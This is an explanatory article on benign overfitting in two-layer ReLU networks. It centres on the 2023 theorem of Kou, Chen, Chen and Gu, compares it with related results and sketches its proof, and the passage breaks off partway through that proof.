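# Benign overfitting in two-layer ReLU networks: the 2023 theorem of Kou, Chen, Chen and Gu and the work that extended it

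## Background: fitting noisy data without losing accuracy

Benign overfitting occurs when a machine learning model fits every example in its training data, including the wrongly labelled ones, and still predicts new data about as well as any model could. Large neural networks often fit their data perfectly and predict well, although statisticians had long treated a perfect fit to noisy data as a warning sign, because a model that fits the errors in its data would be expected to repeat them. Since about 2017, theorists have tried to work out when overfitting is benign, first for linear models and later for small neural networks.

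### Training error, test error and Bayes risk

Suppose someone wants a program that tells photos of cats from photos of dogs. They collect 1,000 labelled photos, called the training set, and an algorithm uses them to pick a classifier, which is a function from photos to labels. The training error is the share of those 1,000 photos that the classifier gets wrong. The test error is the probability that it gets a new photo from the same source wrong. People care about the test error, but the algorithm can only compute the training error.

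Now suppose the person labelling the photos makes random mistakes, so that each photo gets the opposite of its true label with probability $p = 0.1$. This is label-flipping noise of rate $p$. About 100 of the training labels are now wrong, and nothing marks which ones. If the test photos are mislabelled at random in the same way, even a classifier that recognises every animal will disagree with the label 10% of the time. No classifier can do better, because nothing in a photo predicts whether its label is wrong. The lowest test error any classifier can reach is the Bayes risk, which here equals $p$, or 10%.

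(Papers differ in how they count noise. Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, replaces a label by a coin toss with probability $q$. Half of the tosses land on the correct label by luck, so a Bayes risk of zero becomes $q/2$.)

A classifier interpolates the training set if its training error is zero. In the example, an interpolating classifier mislabels about 100 training photos. How much this increases the error on new photos depends on the classifier. The nearest-neighbour rule gives a new photo the label of the most similar training photo. If that training photo always shows the same kind of animal as the new one, the rule errs only when exactly one of the two photos' labels is flipped, which has probability $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9$, or 18%. This overfitting is harmful because the test error is 8 percentage points above the Bayes risk, and more photos won't close the gap. Overfitting would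 be benign if the classifier fit all 1,000 labels, including the wrong ones, and still had a test error close to 10%.

### What classical theory expected, and what networks did

Classical learning theory controls test error by limiting the set of functions from which the algorithm may choose. Its typical guarantee holds for every function in the set at once:

$$\text{test error} - \text{training error} \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{\text{capacity}}{n}}$$

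Here $n$ is the number of training examples, and capacity measures how flexible the set of functions is. One standard measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that functions in the set can label in every possible way. If the capacity is small next to $n$, the training error is a fair guide to the test error. But if the capacity is too small, the set may contain no good classifier. So in this theory, an intermediate capacity is best.

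A set of functions that can fit 1,000 arbitrary labels has a VC dimension of at least 1,000. The guarantee then becomes that the gap between training and test error is at most about 1, which is true of any classifier. This doesn't imply that the classifier will perform badly, but textbooks still took it as a practical warning against fitting the training data exactly. Belkin cites a popular one, according to which a model with zero training error will "typically generalize poorly".

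In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a version of the Inception image network, with about 1.6 million parameters, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 small images in ten classes. With the true labels and no explicit regularisation (no added penalty or restriction against complicated solutions), the network classified all the training images correctly and 85.75% of the test images. When they replaced every training label with a random one and kept the same training settings, the network again fitted all the training images, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the 10% expected from guessing. The network therefore had too much capacity for the classical guarantee to be informative, yet it predicted well when trained on the true labels.

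They also corrupted only a fraction of the labels. The networks fitted the corrupted training set at every noise level, while test error rose steadily towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing. Networks can therefore memorise some wrong labels and still learn from the right ones, but these experiments don't show that they stay close to the Bayes risk, which is a much stronger property.

Better evidence for the stronger property came from simpler models. A kernel machine predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, $f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i K(x_i, x)$, where the similarity function $K$ is fixed and only the weights $\alpha_i$ are learned. In *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) fitted kernel machines exactly to synthetic data whose Bayes risk they could calculate. The interpolating machines performed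 at the Bayes-optimal level with 1% label noise and slightly worse with 10%. They stayed close to the Bayes risk even with 80% of the labels corrupted, so the effect doesn't require a deep network.

These experiments also make it hard to rescue the classical guarantee by finding a better measure of capacity. Belkin considers a clean two-class problem with 80% of the labels replaced by coin tosses. The Bayes risk is then 40%, guessing has an error of 50%, and the interpolating classifier has a training error of zero. A bound on the gap between training and test error must therefore be at least 0.4 to be correct and below 0.5 to be useful. Generalisation bounds usually have constants and logarithmic factors that are far too loose for that, and the usual capacity measures have no obvious way to track the noise level. *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*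 (2020) proves that in linear regression, a broad class of bounds computed from the fitted model must be too large by a constant for some quite ordinary data distribution.

What remains is to assume more about the data, as Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) explicitly conclude in *Deep learning*, a survey of the statistical theory. The alternative is to say that training picks the "simplest" of the many interpolating functions and that simple functions predict well. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that no theorem links this kind of simplicity, a property of one function rather than of a set of functions, to good prediction. Their objection to the general claim seems right. A theorem about a fully specified data distribution can establish this link, but only for that distribution.

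### Benign overfitting in linear regression

The term comes from Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, who looked for the phenomenon in about the simplest setting where it could occur. The task is to predict a number $y$ from a vector $x$, where $y = x^\top\theta^* + \text{noise}$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$. If the parameter vector $\theta$ has more coordinates than there are training examples, infinitely many choices of $\theta$ fit the data exactly. Most of them predict terribly. The paper studies the shortest one, the minimum-norm interpolator:

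$$\hat\theta = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y$$

where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $y$ now lists all the training outputs.

Choosing the shortest interpolator is less arbitrary than it looks, because gradient descent on a linear model ends up there when it starts from $\theta = 0$. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a model, repeatedly computes how the average training loss $L$ changes with each parameter and takes a small step to reduce $L$. Each step is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. In a linear model, every step is a linear combination of the training inputs, so training that starts from $\theta = 0$ stays in the space they span. The shortest interpolator is the only interpolator in that space.

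Whether $\hat\theta$ predicts well depends on how much the inputs vary in different directions. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the variances of $x$ along its principal directions (the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix). Bartlett, Long and colleagues set aside the top $k$ directions, which leaves a total variance of $s_k = \lambda_{k+1} + \lambda_{k+2} + \dots$, and measure the rest with two "effective ranks":

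$$r_k = \frac{s_k}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{s_k^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2 + \lambda_{k+2}^2 + \dots}$$

Both equal the number of remaining directions when these all have the same variance, and both shrink when a few directions dominate. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ exceeds a constant times $n$. Provided $k^*$ is small compared with $n$, fitting the noise raises the expected squared error, up to constant factors, by

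$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k^*}{n} + \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}\right)$$

Upper and lower bounds match, so this is a real characterisation and not just a sufficient condition. (A separate term covers the distortion of $\theta^*$ itself, and it is small when the total variance of the inputs is small relative to $n$.)

In a hypothetical example with $n = 1{,}000$ examples, ten directions with variance 1, and 100,000 weak directions with variance 0.001, $k^* = 10$ and both terms are about 0.01. The noise then adds around 2% of $\sigma^2$ to the error, up to the constant. With only 2,000 weak directions, it would add a constant fraction of $\sigma^2$, and the overfitting would be harmful. So overfitting is benign when a few directions matter for prediction and the unimportant directions far outnumber the examples.

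The model puts the errors in the weak directions. In high dimension $d$, two independent random vectors are almost perpendicular, and the cosine of the angle between them is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Suppose a linear model adds a multiple of one training example's random part to its weights, which corrects its output on that example by 1. Its output on an unrelated input then moves by only about $1/\sqrt{d}$. If the model stores $n$ such corrections with random signs, they mostly cancel on a new input and leave a disturbance of about $\sqrt{n/d}$. For $n = 1{,}000$ and $d = 100{,}000$, that is 0.1. The prediction on the new input is reliable as long as the useful part of the model contributes clearly more than this disturbance, but may be wrong if it contributes less.

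Belkin gives a geometric version. Training points sit at the $d+1$ corners of a simplex (a triangle in two dimensions, a tetrahedron in three), one corner has the wrong label, and the predictor interpolates linearly between the corners. The prediction is wrong on a fraction $2^{-d}$ of the volume, which is a quarter of the triangle in two dimensions and about one part in a million in twenty.

Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin describe the general pattern as a sum, $\hat f = \hat f_0 + \Delta$, where $\hat f_0$ is a simple part that predicts and $\Delta$ is a "spiky" part that absorbs the noise and barely affects test error. In linear models, the covariance of the data determines this split before training begins. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that other details of the distribution can matter too, since Gaussian and non-Gaussian data can give very different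 results for interpolators that minimise a norm other than Euclidean length.

### Two-layer networks and the lazy regime

A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is the function $\sigma(z) = \max\{0, z\}$: it passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. (The bare symbol $\sigma$ meant a noise level above; with an argument it always means this function.) A two-layer ReLU network computes many weighted sums of its input, applies the ReLU to each, and adds up the results. With $m$ neurons that push the output up and $m$ that push it down, it has the form

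$$f(W, x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m} \sigma(\langle w_{+1,r}, x\rangle) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m} \sigma(\langle w_{-1,r}, x\rangle)$$

Each $w$ is the weight vector of one neuron, $W$ is the collection of these vectors, and the predicted label is the sign of $f$. A convolutional network applies the same neurons to each of several patches of the input and adds the results. Such networks can easily memorise their training labels. Zhang and colleagues construct a two-layer ReLU network with only $2n + d$ parameters that can fit any labelling of $n$ points in $d$ dimensions.

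For labels $y = \pm 1$, training usually minimises the average logistic loss,

$$L_S(W) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i f(W, x_i)}\right)$$

The margin of example $i$ is $y_i f(W, x_i)$. It is positive when the network predicts the example's training label, and larger when the prediction is more confident. A margin of 3 gives a loss of about 0.05, and a margin of −3 gives a loss of about 3.05. The loss is also about twenty times as steep at −3 as at 3, so badly fitted examples, including those with flipped labels, have the most influence on the weight updates. The loss never reaches zero, but once its average over the $n$ training examples falls below $(\log 2)/n$, every margin must be positive, which means the network interpolates the training data.

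The linear theory does reach some networks of this kind. If the weights barely move during training, the network stays close to its linear approximation around the starting weights $W_0$:

$$f(W, x) \approx f(W_0, x) + \langle \nabla_W f(W_0, x),\, W - W_0\rangle$$

This is the lazy regime. The expression is still nonlinear in $x$ but linear in the weights, so training amounts to a kernel method with a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel. Very wide networks with suitable random initial weights behave this way. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that almost any model, wide or not, becomes lazy if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large factor.

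They also tested how accurate lazy networks are, using two standard image networks on CIFAR-10. A wide ResNet reached 91.0% test accuracy with ordinary training and 56.7% in the lazy regime, and a wide VGG-11 reached 89.7% and 61.7%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the lazy versions didn't fit their training data (55.0% and 61.0% training accuracy). A linearised network designed to avoid this problem had reached 77.4% elsewhere, which is still well below 91.0%. The lazy approximation seems to lose a good part of what makes ordinary networks work well.

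Bartlett, Long and colleagues warn that their theorem doesn't directly apply even to networks in the lazy regime, because it assumes inputs built from independent components, and the features of a neural tangent kernel don't have that structure. The kernel results don't cover networks outside that regime, because they assume fixed features. An ordinary network's neurons change direction during training, partly in response to the wrongly labelled examples, and no formula like the one for $\hat\theta$ gives the trained weights. A neuron might align with the part of the input that determines the label or with the random part of a few training examples, and the outcome depends on the whole course of training.

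By 2022 a few analyses had gone beyond the lazy regime, but they replaced the ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero, with smooth activation functions. In *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied the ReLU itself, asking "How and when does benign overfitting occur in ReLU neural networks?"

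## The 2023 theorem and the results it built on

Kou and colleagues answered their question for one artificial data distribution and one simple network. Gradient descent brings the network's training error to zero, even on examples with wrong labels, whether the signal in the data is strong or weak. The trained network predicts new data well if the signal is above a certain strength, but misclassifies at least one new input in ten if the signal is clearly below it.

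### The data

Each input has two patches, and each patch is a vector with $d$ coordinates. An example comes about as follows:

1. A fair coin decides the true label $\hat y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$.
2. One patch contains the vector $\hat y\mu$. The signal $\mu$ is the same in every example, and the learner doesn't know it.
3. The other patch contains the noise $\xi$, which consists of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_p$.
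4. The learner receives a label $y$, which equals $\hat y$ with probability $1-p$ and $-\hat y$ with probability $p$.

The two patches come from *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* by Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), who had in mind that some parts of an image are related to its class and others aren't. The model is very rough. In the earlier cat and dog example, every cat would have the same face, every dog would have the photographic negative of that face, and the rest of each photo would be random static. The static has a typical length of $\sigma_p\sqrt d$, so the signal-to-noise ratio $\text{SNR} = \|\mu\|/(\sigma_p\sqrt d)$ is roughly the length of the signal patch divided by the length of the noise patch.

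A wrongly labelled example has the same signal patch as the correctly labelled examples of its true class. It differs from them only in its noise patch, so the network must memorise that patch to fit the wrong label.

The Bayes risk is $p$, because someone who knew $\mu$ could look for it in the two patches and read off the true label. A program that didn't know $\mu$ could find it by comparing two training examples, since the signal patch repeats exactly, up to its sign. A majority vote among the training labels would then show which sign belongs to which class. The task is therefore easy for a purpose-built program, however weak the signal is. The theorem is about whether an ordinary network trained by gradient descent finds the signal.

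### The network

The network is the two-layer ReLU network introduced above, applied to both patches:

$$f(W,x)=\frac1m\sum_{r=1}^m\big[\sigma(\langle w_{+1,r},\hat y\mu\rangle)+\sigma(\langle w_{+1,r},\xi\rangle)\big]-\frac1m\sum_{r=1}^m\big[\sigma(\langle w_{-1,r},\hat y\mu\rangle)+\sigma(\langle w_{-1,r},\xi\rangle)\big]$$

The network has $m$ positive and $m$ negative neurons, also called filters. The order of the patches does not affect its output. Training changes only the filter weights $w$. The second-layer weights stay at $+1/m$ for the positive neurons and $-1/m$ for the negative ones.

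The initial weights are independent Gaussian numbers with a small standard deviation $\sigma_0$. Training minimises the average logistic loss by full-batch gradient descent, using all $n$ examples at every step and a constant learning rate $\eta$. The loss includes no penalty on large weights.

This network is capable of predicting well. Suppose every positive filter equals $c\mu$ and every negative filter equals $-c\mu$, for some positive number $c$. Because $\sigma(z)-\sigma(-z)=z$, the output simplifies to

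$$f = c\,\big(\hat y\,\|\mu\|^2 + \langle \mu,\xi\rangle\big)$$

The first term always has the right sign. The second is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma_p\|\mu\|$, so it outweighs the first only if it falls more than $\|\mu\|/\sigma_p$ standard deviations from its mean in the wrong direction. For $\|\mu\| = 5\sigma_p$, this happens less than once in a million inputs. Such a network disagrees with nearly every wrong training label, since it has memorised nothing. To interpolate, it also has to store something about the noise patches, and the question is how much that increases its error on new inputs.

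### The theorem

The main result, Theorem 4.2, assumes that $d$ is large compared with $n^2$, that $p$ is below a small constant, and that the learning rate and the initial weights are small enough, among other conditions. Choose a target loss $\varepsilon$ and a small failure probability $\delta$. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random training set and the random initial weights, there is a training step

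$$t = \tilde O\!\left(\frac{m\,n}{\eta\,\varepsilon\,\sigma_p^2\,d}\right)$$

at which all of the following hold (the $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors):

- **Training loss:** $L_S(W^{(t)}) \le \varepsilon$.
- **Strong signal:** if $n\|\mu\|^4 \ge C_1\sigma_p^4 d$, the test error is at most $p + \exp\!\left(-\dfrac{n\|\mu\|^4}{C_2\,\sigma_p^4\,d}\right)$.
- **Weak signal:** if $n\|\mu\|^4 \le C_3\sigma_p^4 d$, the test error is at least $p + 0.1$.

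The numbers $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ are constants that don't depend on $n$, $d$, $m$ or the signal. (Kou and colleagues describe $C_3$ as "sufficiently large", but this must be a slip, because their proof only works if it is small.)

Halving the target training loss roughly doubles the number of steps. A loss of $\varepsilon = 1/(4n)$, or 0.0025 for 100 examples, is below $(\log 2)/n$ and therefore guarantees that the network classifies every training example correctly. The bound on the training loss applies on both sides of the threshold, so zero training error does not indicate whether the network will predict well on new data.

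**Strong signal.** Both conditions compare the same quantity with a constant, and it has a shorter form:

$$\frac{n\|\mu\|^4}{\sigma_p^4 d} = n\,d\,\text{SNR}^4$$

Doubling the length of the signal increases this quantity as much as collecting 16 times as many examples. Suppose $n = 100$, $d = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $\sigma_p = 1$, so that the noise patches have length 1,000. The quantity then equals 1 when $\|\mu\| = 10$, so the network can learn a signal about 1% as long as the noise, up to the unknown constants.

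A rough calculation shows where the fourth power comes from. If the network has fitted its training examples with margins of about 1, the signal it has learned contributes about $n\cdot\text{SNR}^2$ to its output on a new input. The noise patches it has memorised mostly cancel, as in the linear model, and leave a disturbance of about $\sqrt{n/d}$. Their ratio is $\sqrt{n\,d\,\text{SNR}^4}$, so the signal outweighs the disturbance when $n\,d\,\text{SNR}^4$ is large.

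At the threshold, where $n\,d\,\text{SNR}^4 = C_1$, the bound on the excess error is the constant $\exp(-C_1/C_2)$, so crossing the threshold doesn't guarantee a test error close to $p$. The bound falls exponentially as $n\,d\,\text{SNR}^4$ grows, reaching 0.01 at about $4.6\,C_2$. Benign overfitting in the strict sense, where the test error approaches the Bayes risk, requires $n\,d\,\text{SNR}^4$ to grow without limit.

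**Weak signal.** If the network misjudges the true label of a new input with probability $e$, its test error is

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)\,e = p + (1-2p)\,e$$

A test error of at least $p + 0.1$ therefore means that the network misjudges at least 10% of new inputs, and it may well misjudge more. The theorem doesn't distinguish between a network that is right 85% of the time and one that guesses at random ($e = 0.5$).

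Kou and colleagues call the transition sharp, meaning that the two conditions have the same form and differ only in their constants. Neither bound on the test error applies when $n\,d\,\text{SNR}^4$ lies between $C_3$ and $C_1$. Because of the fourth power, this gap is narrower when measured in signal strength. If $C_1$ were 10,000 times as large as $C_3$, the lengths of $\mu$ that the theorem doesn't cover would span a factor of 10. That would still be a wide gap in any actual experiment, and the proof doesn't give values for the constants. The theorem therefore shows how the threshold scales with $n$, $d$ and $\sigma_p$, but not where it lies for a particular dataset.

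The proof establishes both test-error bounds for a long stretch of training, although the theorem mentions only a single step $t$. The stretch begins at a step $T_1$ of order $nm/(\eta\sigma_p^2 d)$, by which time the network has partly memorised every noise patch. It ends at a step $T^*$, which can be as late as any fixed polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $d$, $n$ and $m$, divided by $\eta$. Since $T_1$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$, the bounds apply well before the training loss becomes tiny, as well as long afterwards. They don't extend to unlimited training, because the required dimension grows with $\log T^*$.

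The theorem doesn't cover the steps before $T_1$ either, so it leaves open whether stopping very early would help when the signal is weak. It probably wouldn't help much, since the proof shows that the signal and noise coefficients grow in a nearly fixed ratio from the start.

### Three earlier theorems

Two groups besides Cao's had proved similar results for networks outside the lazy regime: Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, and Xu and Gu (2023), in *Benign overfitting of non-smooth neural networks beyond lazy training*. The table gives all four theorems in the same notation, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

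| | Network and activation | Signal and noise | Wrong training labels | Steps to reach loss $\varepsilon$ | Predicts well when SNR exceeds | Result for weaker signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frei and colleagues | fully connected, smoothed leaky ReLU | added together | small fraction, chosen by an adversary | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $(nd)^{-1/4}$ | none for the trained network |
| Cao and colleagues | convolutional, ReLU to a power $q>2$ | separate patches | none | $1/\varepsilon$ | $n^{-1/q}$ | constant test loss |
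| Xu and Gu | fully connected, ReLU and others | added together | small fraction, chosen by an adversary | $1/\varepsilon$ | $(nd)^{-1/4}$ | none for the trained network |
| Kou and colleagues | convolutional, ReLU | separate patches | random, rate $p$ | $1/\varepsilon$ | $(nd)^{-1/4}$ | test error at least $p+0.1$ |

### How the activation moves the threshold

Cao and colleagues' earlier result is the closest in method to the 2023 theorem. They use the same network and data, except that every label is correct, the noise is exactly perpendicular to $\mu$, and the activation is $\max\{0,z\}^q$ with $q>2$. If $n\cdot\text{SNR}^q$ is large enough, the training loss reaches $\varepsilon$ and the test loss is at most $6\varepsilon + \exp(-n^2)$. If $n\cdot\text{SNR}^q$ is small enough, the training loss still reaches $\varepsilon$, but the test loss stays above a positive constant.

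With this activation, training is a race between the signal and the noise. The slope of $\max\{0,z\}^q$ is $q z^{q-1}$ for positive $z$, so a filter that already responds strongly to a patch receives larger updates from it and speeds up. From small initial weights, learning the signal and memorising a noise patch take about

$$\frac{m}{\eta\,\sigma_0^{q-2}\,\|\mu\|^q}\quad\text{and}\quad \frac{n\,m}{\eta\,\sigma_0^{q-2}\,(\sigma_p\sqrt d)^q}$$

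steps respectively. Memorising has an extra factor of $n$ because the signal appears in all $n$ examples, and each noise patch in only one. If the network learns the signal first, it fits the data that way, the loss shrinks, and it has little reason left to memorise. If it memorises first, the signal gets left behind. The signal wins when $n\cdot\text{SNR}^q$ is greater than 1.

A plain ReLU has slope 1 wherever it is active, so learning does not accelerate as the activation grows. The network learns the signal and memorises the noise at the same time, and whether it classifies a new input correctly depends on how their effects compare on that input.

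This makes a large difference to the threshold. With $n = 100$, $m = 10$ and $d = 10^{12}$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the SNR threshold is $100^{-1/3}$, or about 0.2, for the cubed ReLU ($q = 3$) and $(10^{14})^{-1/4}$, or about 0.0003, for the plain ReLU. The dimension in this example is unrealistically large because, for $q = 3$, the theorem of Cao and colleagues assumes that $d$ is at least about $m^4n^4$.

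The regimes in which the two networks predict well don't overlap. The dimension condition of Kou and colleagues keeps the SNR below about $n^{-1/2}$, which is 0.1 in the example, and $n^{-1/q}$ is larger than that when $q>2$. So with an SNR of 0.01 and correct labels, the ReLU network has a tiny test error and the cubed version has a constant test loss.

These results don't establish that the plain ReLU is better, for two reasons. First, the theorems assume different initial weights, which might explain some of the difference. In this range, $\sigma_0$ must be at least about $n/(\sigma_p d)$ for the powered ReLU and at most about $\sqrt n/(\sigma_p d)$ for the plain one. Second, a constant test loss is a weaker failure than a constant test error, because a network whose outputs are tiny but have the right sign makes no mistakes and still has a logistic loss close to $\log 2$.

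Correct training labels also make the problem easier. Cao and colleagues suggest that flipping some labels wouldn't change their main message, but part of the theorem would have to change. Above the threshold, the network's noise coefficients stay about as small as they were at the start, so the network can't memorise the noise patch, which is the only way it could fit a wrong label. They use "benign overfitting" to describe a perfect fit to clean data, which is less surprising than a perfect fit to data with errors in it.

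### Signal and noise in the same vector

Frei and colleagues did allow wrong labels. Their inputs have the form $x = \hat y\mu + z$, where the noise $z$ is added to the signal instead of filling a separate part of the input. Each coordinate of $z$ has variance about 1, so $\sigma_p = 1$ in the notation used here. The noise doesn't have to be Gaussian. An adversary may choose which training labels to flip, up to a small constant fraction.

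After a number of steps of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, the training loss is at most $\varepsilon$ and the test error is at most

$$p + 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{n\|\mu\|^4}{C\,d}\right)$$

Kou's group later obtained the same exponent. Frei and colleagues derive it by comparing the network's average margin on a new, correctly labelled input with the overall size of its weights. This ratio is at least a constant times $\|\mu\|^2\sqrt{n/d}$. The size of the weights limits how fast the network's output can change with its input, so noise in the input rarely moves the output far from its average. The probability of a wrong sign falls exponentially with the square of the ratio, which gives the exponent $n\|\mu\|^4/d$, up to a constant factor.

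Their proof relies on a smoothed version of the leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs and a rounded corner at zero. Because the slope is never zero, every example updates every neuron at every step. Because the corner is rounded, a first-order approximation accurately predicts how a small step changes the output. The ordinary ReLU has neither property. A neuron with a negative input has slope zero and receives no update from that example. If this happens for all examples, the neuron never changes again (the "dying ReLU" problem).

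Xu and Gu cite a lower bound by Giraud and Verzelen for data in which signal and noise share a vector. It shows that no learning method can have an error on the true labels below about $\exp(-c\,n\|\mu\|^4/d)$ in the relevant range, where $c$ is a constant. If $n\|\mu\|^4$ is much smaller than $d$, the training set doesn't contain enough information about $\mu$ for any method to do well. With separate patches, the training set does contain enough information, and a good setting of the weights exists as long as $\|\mu\|$ is several times $\sigma_p$, but gradient descent doesn't find it when the signal is weak.

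George, Murray and colleagues (2023) draw the same distinction in *Training shallow ReLU networks on noisy data using hinge loss*. They proved a failure result for fully connected ReLU networks on data where a perfect classifier exists, using the hinge loss, which is zero once a margin reaches 1. Comparing their results with those for the logistic loss, they suggest that overfitting is benign when the squared SNR lies roughly between $1/\sqrt{nd}$ and $1/n$, though they warn that the theorems aren't directly comparable. Still, the lower end corresponds to the same SNR threshold, $(nd)^{-1/4}$, and the upper end to the limit of $n^{-1/2}$ that the 2023 theorem places on the SNR. Above that limit, networks trained with the hinge loss don't fit the wrong labels.

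### Was the ReLU case still open?

In April 2023, Xu and Gu presented a theorem on benign overfitting in ReLU networks at a conference. It covers the plain ReLU, outside the lazy regime, with wrong labels. Kou and colleagues wrote in their abstract that benign overfitting in ReLU networks "remains an open problem", which was no longer true when their paper appeared at another conference in late July. They don't cite Xu and Gu's paper, but they had posted a first version of their own in March, so the two groups probably worked in parallel.

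Xu and Gu's theorem applies to fully connected networks and the same kind of data as the theorem of Frei and colleagues. The activation can be any function that is zero at zero, never decreases, and has a slope of at most 1 everywhere and at least some positive constant for positive inputs. This includes the ReLU and the unsmoothed leaky ReLU. The training loss falls below $\varepsilon$ after on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ steps and stays there. The trained network mispredicts a new input's true label with probability at most $\exp(-n\|\mu\|^4/(Cd))$.

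To deal with dying ReLUs, they first show that at the start of training, every example activates a constant fraction of the neurons that push the output towards its label. They then show that these neurons stay active for that example throughout training. So every example, even a wrongly labelled one, has enough active neurons for training to lower its loss.

To prove the bound on new inputs, Xu and Gu look at the total change in each neuron since the start of training. Over the whole training set, the random overlaps between a new input and the training examples mostly cancel, so $\|\mu\|^4$ only has to be at least of order $d/n$, up to a logarithmic factor. Showing that every training step improves the output on a new input would require $\|\mu\|^4$ to be at least of order $d$, because the overlap with a single training example can otherwise prevent a step from improving it.

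In some ways this theorem is more general than the one for separate patches. The noise doesn't have to be Gaussian, an adversary may choose which labels are wrong, and the bounds hold however long training continues. If the open problem was whether a ReLU network can overfit benignly outside the lazy regime, Xu and Gu have at least as good a claim to have solved it as Kou et al.

Kou and colleagues also asked when benign overfitting happens, which was still an open question. Xu and Gu assume a signal above the threshold and prove nothing about the trained network below it. Their paper lists characterising the limits of benign overfitting in two-layer networks as an open problem. Kou and colleagues' bound of $p + 0.1$ does this up to a constant factor for data with separate patches. Cao and colleagues already had a two-sided result, but for correct labels, a different activation and a threshold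 that does not carry over to the ReLU. The 2023 theorem is new in combining a two-sided result with a plain ReLU network and wrong labels. The network interpolates the wrong labels on both sides of the threshold, but below it the network predicts poorly on new data, even though the same network with other weights could have predicted almost perfectly.

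## How the proof works

No formula gives the trained weights, so Kou and colleagues follow them through training. They describe each filter by one coefficient for the signal and one for each training example's noise patch. Most of the proof is about how large these coefficients become, and the bounds on the test error follow from their sizes.

### Splitting a filter into signal and noise

A gradient step adds multiples of training patches to each filter, and every training patch is $\mu$, $-\mu$ or one of the noise vectors $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_n$. After any number of steps, a filter therefore has the form

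$$w_{j,r} = w_{j,r}^{(0)} + j\,\gamma_{j,r}\,\frac{\mu}{\|\mu\|^2} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_{j,r,i}\,\frac{\xi_i}{\|\xi_i\|^2}$$

where $j$ is the filter's sign ($+1$ or $-1$), $r$ is its number among the $m$ filters of that sign, and $w^{(0)}_{j,r}$ is its initial weight vector. This is the signal-noise decomposition, which Cao and colleagues had used for their powered ReLU.

The patches are almost perpendicular to one another and the initial weights are tiny, so with the squared lengths divided out, the filter's response to $\mu$ (the inner product $\langle w_{j,r},\mu\rangle$) is about $j\gamma_{j,r}$, and its response to $\xi_i$ is about $\rho_{j,r,i}$. The signal coefficient $\gamma$ measures how much of the signal the filter has learned, and the noise coefficients $\rho$ measure how much of the noise it has memorised. All the coefficients start at zero.

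To write down how they change, let

$$g_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,y_i f(W,x_i)}}$$

be the steepness of the logistic loss at example $i$. It is about 1/2 at the start of training, when the network's outputs are close to zero, and it shrinks towards zero as the example's margin grows. Call a filter active on a patch if its response to the patch is positive. One step of gradient descent then changes the coefficients as follows:

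$$\gamma_{j,r} \;\leftarrow\; \gamma_{j,r} + \frac{\eta\|\mu\|^2}{nm}\Bigg(\sum_{\substack{i\ \text{correctly labelled},\\ \text{active on } \hat y_i\mu}} g_i \;-\; \sum_{\substack{i\ \text{flipped},\\ \text{active on } \hat y_i\mu}} g_i\Bigg)$$

$$\rho_{j,r,i} \;\leftarrow\; \rho_{j,r,i} + j\,y_i\,\frac{\eta\|\xi_i\|^2}{nm}\,g_i \quad\text{if the filter is active on } \xi_i$$

The second sum in the rule for $\gamma$ comes from the wrongly labelled examples and reduces $\gamma$. To lower the loss on a dog photo labelled "cat", gradient descent moves the output for the dog's signal patch towards "cat", which undoes part of the effect of the correctly labelled dog photos.

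If all labels are correct, the second sum is empty and $\gamma$ can never fall. Cao and colleagues rely on this throughout their proof. With flipped labels, $\gamma$ could fall even if few labels are wrong, and the proof has to rule this out. Suppose a filter is active on the signal patches of 100 examples, 10 of them flipped, and the network has a margin of 3 on the correct examples and −3 on the flipped ones. The correct examples then contribute $90 \times 0.047 \approx 4.3$ to the bracket and the flipped ones $10 \times 0.953 \approx 9.5$, so $\gamma$ falls.

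Flipped labels don't matter in the rule for $\rho$, because the network memorises each noise patch with whatever label the example has. The coefficient rises if $y_i = j$ and falls if $y_i = -j$, but it stops falling once the filter's response to $\xi_i$ turns negative, because the filter is then inactive on that patch. Since the initial responses are tiny, the negative coefficients stay small. So the network stores a noise patch almost entirely in filters whose sign matches the training label.

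### Why signal and noise grow in a fixed ratio

The proof next compares $\gamma$ with the sum of a filter's positive noise coefficients. The comparison depends on which filters are active on which noise patches, and that could in principle change at every step.

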